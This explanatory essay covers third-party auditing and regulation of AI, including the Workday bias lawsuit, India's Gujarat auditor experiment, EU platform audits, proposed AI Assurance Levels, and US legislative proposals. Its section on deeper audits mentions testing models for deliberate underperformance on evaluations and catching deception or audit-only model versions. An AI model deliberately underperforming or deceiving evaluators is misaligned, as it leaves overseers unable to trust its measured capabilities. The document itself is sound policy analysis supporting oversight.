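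Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy, which avoids some legal fights because they don't need a new power to turn down a product. Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring audits of AI that public bodies buy, with the strictest terms in areas such as health and defence. But a company could sell a carefully tested version to the government and a weaker one to everyone else, in which case the condition would protect only the public body.

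Liability applies after harm has happened. A court has to decide whether the company took reasonable care, which is easier if there is a recognised standard for testing. Legislators can also give audited companies a legal benefit. California's benefit is weak because a court only has to treat the audit as relevant. Under a stronger version, courts would presume that an audited company had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Companies would then want the easiest audit that qualified, so the audit standard would also need to be stricter.

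### What a lawsuit can bring out

Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). New York City's bias audits would not have tested two of his three claims, because they do not have to cover age or disability.

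In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. In a case like Mobley's, the applicant's lawyers can ask for selection rates, internal bias tests and emails about the results. If the company refuses, the judge can order it to hand them over. The applicant's experts can then calculate impact ratios from the company's records.

Discovery has already produced some information about who used Workday's tools. In July 2025 the court ordered the company to identify customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a screening business it had bought. New York City has no comparable list of employers that use such tools.

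In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the claims include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. The judge had already pushed back against Workday's "odd" argument that the state's civil rights laws did not apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The ruling only lets the claims go ahead, and three years after Mobley sued, no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

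Discovery can also discourage testing, since a bad result may become evidence against the company. Its lawyers may advise it not to test, or commission the test themselves and claim that the result is confidential legal advice. A legal duty to test, like the one the EU plans for hiring tools, removes the option of not testing.

The documents companies hand over in discovery also don't always reach the public, because judges often let companies keep sensitive ones confidential and a settlement can end a case before trial. By the time a court rules, the vendor may have replaced the software. Lawsuits are therefore better at exposing what went wrong in one product than at showing which products now on sale are safe.

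### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

Most audit laws let the company choose and pay its auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested an alternative, conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories likely to pollute heavily to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing false reports.

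Nobody trusted the audit results. A proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but factories under the old system said they paid 24,000 on average. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. At those prices, many auditors were probably reporting some measurements they hadn't taken.

The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

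- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the audit found.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a gap for each pollutant:

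gap = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of the back-check readings

For example, if the auditor reports 120 units of a pollutant, the back-check finds 150, and the standard deviation is 100, the gap is −0.3 standard deviations. That was about the average gap under the old system, where auditors made factories look cleaner than they were. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

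Under the old system, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit 29% of the time. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. So the main cause was probably the change in incentives rather than a better group of auditors.

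The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations. Once auditors reported those violations honestly, the worst polluters faced a greater risk of these penalties.

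The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could undermine the effect of a higher fee by paying the auditor on the side. Back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get rehired. There is some non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year.

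### How much of this carries over to AI

The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But AI has the same basic problem, since developers usually choose their evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Formal safeguards may not be enough to fix this, as Gujarat already had certification, limits on repeat audits and penalties for cheating before the trial. A law like Illinois's, which bans conflicts of interest but lets the developer choose the auditor, could have the same problem.

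The solution is harder to apply to AI. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants with the same equipment, and the law set a limit for each one. If their readings were far apart, the auditor had probably made a mistake or lied. Two honest teams testing an AI model for hacking ability may get different results because one gave the model more attempts or wrote better prompts. Paying them to agree would encourage them to use the same method, even if it was a poor one.

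There are also far fewer AI auditors. The trial began with 42 audit firms in two regions, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, spread across non-profits and government institutes. If only three firms are qualified to audit a handful of developers, each developer will soon know all of them and can reward a lenient one with consulting work or jobs for its staff.

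The Gujarat system would suit New York's bias audits much better, because many employers need an audit and every auditor uses the same formula. The city could assign auditors at random, charge employers a flat fee, and pay a second firm to recalculate a fifth of the impact ratios from the original records. This would catch invented data and arithmetic errors, but not employers who wrongly claim that the law does not cover them. It also would not fill the gaps in the data left by applicants who did not state their race.

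For frontier models, back-checks could start by testing only whether the first auditor reported its results honestly. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model, with the same prompts and limits on computing power. If the results differed by more than chance would explain, the regulator could ask why. This would not show whether the auditor had chosen the right tests.

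Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay for its own audit, including a levy on the whole industry, a fund run by a regulator, and payments from insurers or large customers. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

Insurers may help hold companies accountable because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, so it has less reason to pay for tests for discrimination that nobody sues over, or for a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed the policy's limit.

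### Platform audits in the EU

The EU already requires some technology companies to be audited, although the audits have no settled benchmarks. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets duties such as explaining why it removed a post, handling complaints, and assessing risks to elections or children.

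The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. After either of the last two, the platform has a month to say what it will change or explain why it will not follow a recommendation. The platform must later publish the auditor's report and its response. The platform chooses the auditor, but the law bans fees that depend on the result and limits what other services the auditor may sell to the platform.

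Most of the first reports came out in late 2024. They gave the public its first duty-by-duty account of what an outsider had checked, and several platforms received negative conclusions. But many of the duties are vague, and the rules for these audits require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance. For example, platforms must handle complaints "in a timely manner". If one platform defines this as two days and another as two weeks, both can meet their own benchmark, and a reader who compares only the auditors' conclusions will learn little about which is faster.

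The audits do not seem to drive enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, but it had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any audit reports existed. It is also hard to tell whether the audits have made platforms safer, because the Act covers every platform above the threshold and so there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat.

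Still, the platform audits show that governments can start without complete standards. A regulator can use the first reports to see where auditors had to rely on a company's own definition, and then decide which terms to define next. The risk is that companies' definitions become the accepted standard before the regulator writes its own.

### Deeper audits

The table compares the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, with their January 2026 estimates of when each would be feasible.

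| Level | Length | Main access | What the audit could find | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Ordinary queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Obvious failures in one system | Already |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Gaps between what the company says and what it does | Early to mid-2026 |
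| 3 | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and safety-related messages | Subtle errors and undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception | Possibly late 2027 |

The last two estimates assumed that large investments would begin soon. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

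Moving from the first level to the second matters most for accountability. At the first level, an auditor might spend three weeks sending a model questions and find no sign that it can help with a cyberattack, but would rely on the company's description of how it trained the model. At the second level, the auditor would rerun some of the company's own tests, remove the model's safeguards, and look for deliberate underperformance. The auditor would also check that customers get the same model, so a company could no longer pass by preparing a safer version for the audit.

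One proposal for keeping auditors honest is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the non-profit body that oversees accounting firms in the United States. It could take away an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The proposal also includes legal protection for researchers and auditors who test systems in good faith, since a company's terms of use may forbid the attacks a good tester would try.

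Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would benefit if more companies had to hire evaluators. They also know better than most what access auditors lack. The levels would give regulators a useful vocabulary for describing how thoroughly an auditor looked, but they don't set how much risk is acceptable, and an auditor could conclude with very high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

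The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, is more concerned with whom an audit system serves. CDT sets eight conditions for effective outside assessment. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), it warns that a badly built system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It says New York's hiring law appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

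*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), argues that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise, but accepts that reliable tests are "notoriously difficult" to build. CDT is also concerned about neglected harms, which is a good reason not to model every AI audit on frontier audits. A company could pass a detailed audit of cyberattack and biological weapons risks while its hiring tool rejected qualified applicants because of their age.

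### Power to block a model

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expanded on his June call for outside tests and a power to block releases. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over how fast the whole field advances.

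Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes Dario Amodei's proposal for government agencies, or outside organisations they license, to test AI models. The government could block a model's training or internal use as well as its release, so a company could not avoid the rules by keeping a dangerous model to itself. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

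The plan does not set the level at which a risk becomes unacceptable. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a confidential Anthropic draft that proposed a threshold. Under the draft, the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

No test measures future deaths, so testers could not check a model against these figures directly. They would have to estimate how likely an attack was and how much the model would contribute to it. If they thought a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people, officials would still have to decide whether that counts as threatening more than 50 deaths. The limit therefore needs to specify a probability as well as a number of deaths, and current tests give little basis for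 estimating that probability.

Amodei's proposed waiting period depends less on such estimates. A much more capable new model could not help develop its successors during this period, which *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Stanton. A regulator can check dates in a company's records without knowing whether the model is safe, though the regulator would still need a test to decide which models are much more capable. A company could also wait without learning anything, so the period is useful only if evaluators have access to the model during that time.

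Amodei's plan would give evaluators inside each company "roughly employee-like access". In September, two specialists had told Krywko that Amodei's earlier version of the idea could compromise the evaluators' independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, said that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks would start to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

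But Chiodo also said that auditors mainly need access to people, and that without it, a million documents would be no more useful than none. A regulator could reduce the risk of capture by choosing the evaluators itself and rotating them between companies. Gujarat's limits on repeat audits had little success, so rotation alone is unlikely to work.

Anthropic said in September that it would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable, but it kept the right to remove proprietary or security-sensitive information. The company would then decide what counts as sensitive in a report about itself. A second auditor with access to the full report could check whether the redactions were reasonable. METR has already done something similar, reviewing an unredacted safety document and commenting publicly on what the company had removed.

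In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would also let the government stop a model, but only in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Under the bill, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days unless renewed. The government would have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a licensing system would require the company to show that it is safe.

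The bill leaves technical standards to outside experts. The Foundation for American Innovation considers this one of its main strengths, because tests written into a statute would soon be out of date. This approach also gives those experts a lot of power, so their independence matters more. The bill would require the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on whether outside verifiers were independent of the AI industry.

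### Who would benefit from the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large developers can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses building small custom models cannot. If an audit cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million in revenue would spend 10%.

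The objection is serious for rules that cover every company, but legislators can exempt small ones. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal applied only to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz (2026). A start-up with $50 million in revenue would normally be exempt.

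Exemptions also carry risks. VandeHei and Allen write that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that a specialised model might be dangerous in one area even if it does badly on general benchmarks. A rule based on size would miss such a model, but extending the rule to cover it would bring back the costs Sacks describes. One compromise would be a cheap screening test for smaller models in dangerous fields, with a full audit only for those that reached a set score.

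In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Karpf (2026) distrusts Amodei's position for a different reason. Responding to an earlier essay by Amodei, he agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should police itself, pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company's commercial interest is a good reason not to let it choose the tests or the testers, even though that interest does not make its proposal wrong. Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

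The order in which governments introduce these measures also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the list of duties in a plan OpenAI published in June was really "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". For example, companies cannot publish comparable results until common tests exist.

Federal legislation may have a better chance in 2027. Developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen wrote in early December that no new laws or real enforcement had followed Amodei's first call for oversight. Stanton reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto whatever they pass. If it vetoed a bill requiring federal testing, Democrats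 would need enough Republican votes to override the veto.
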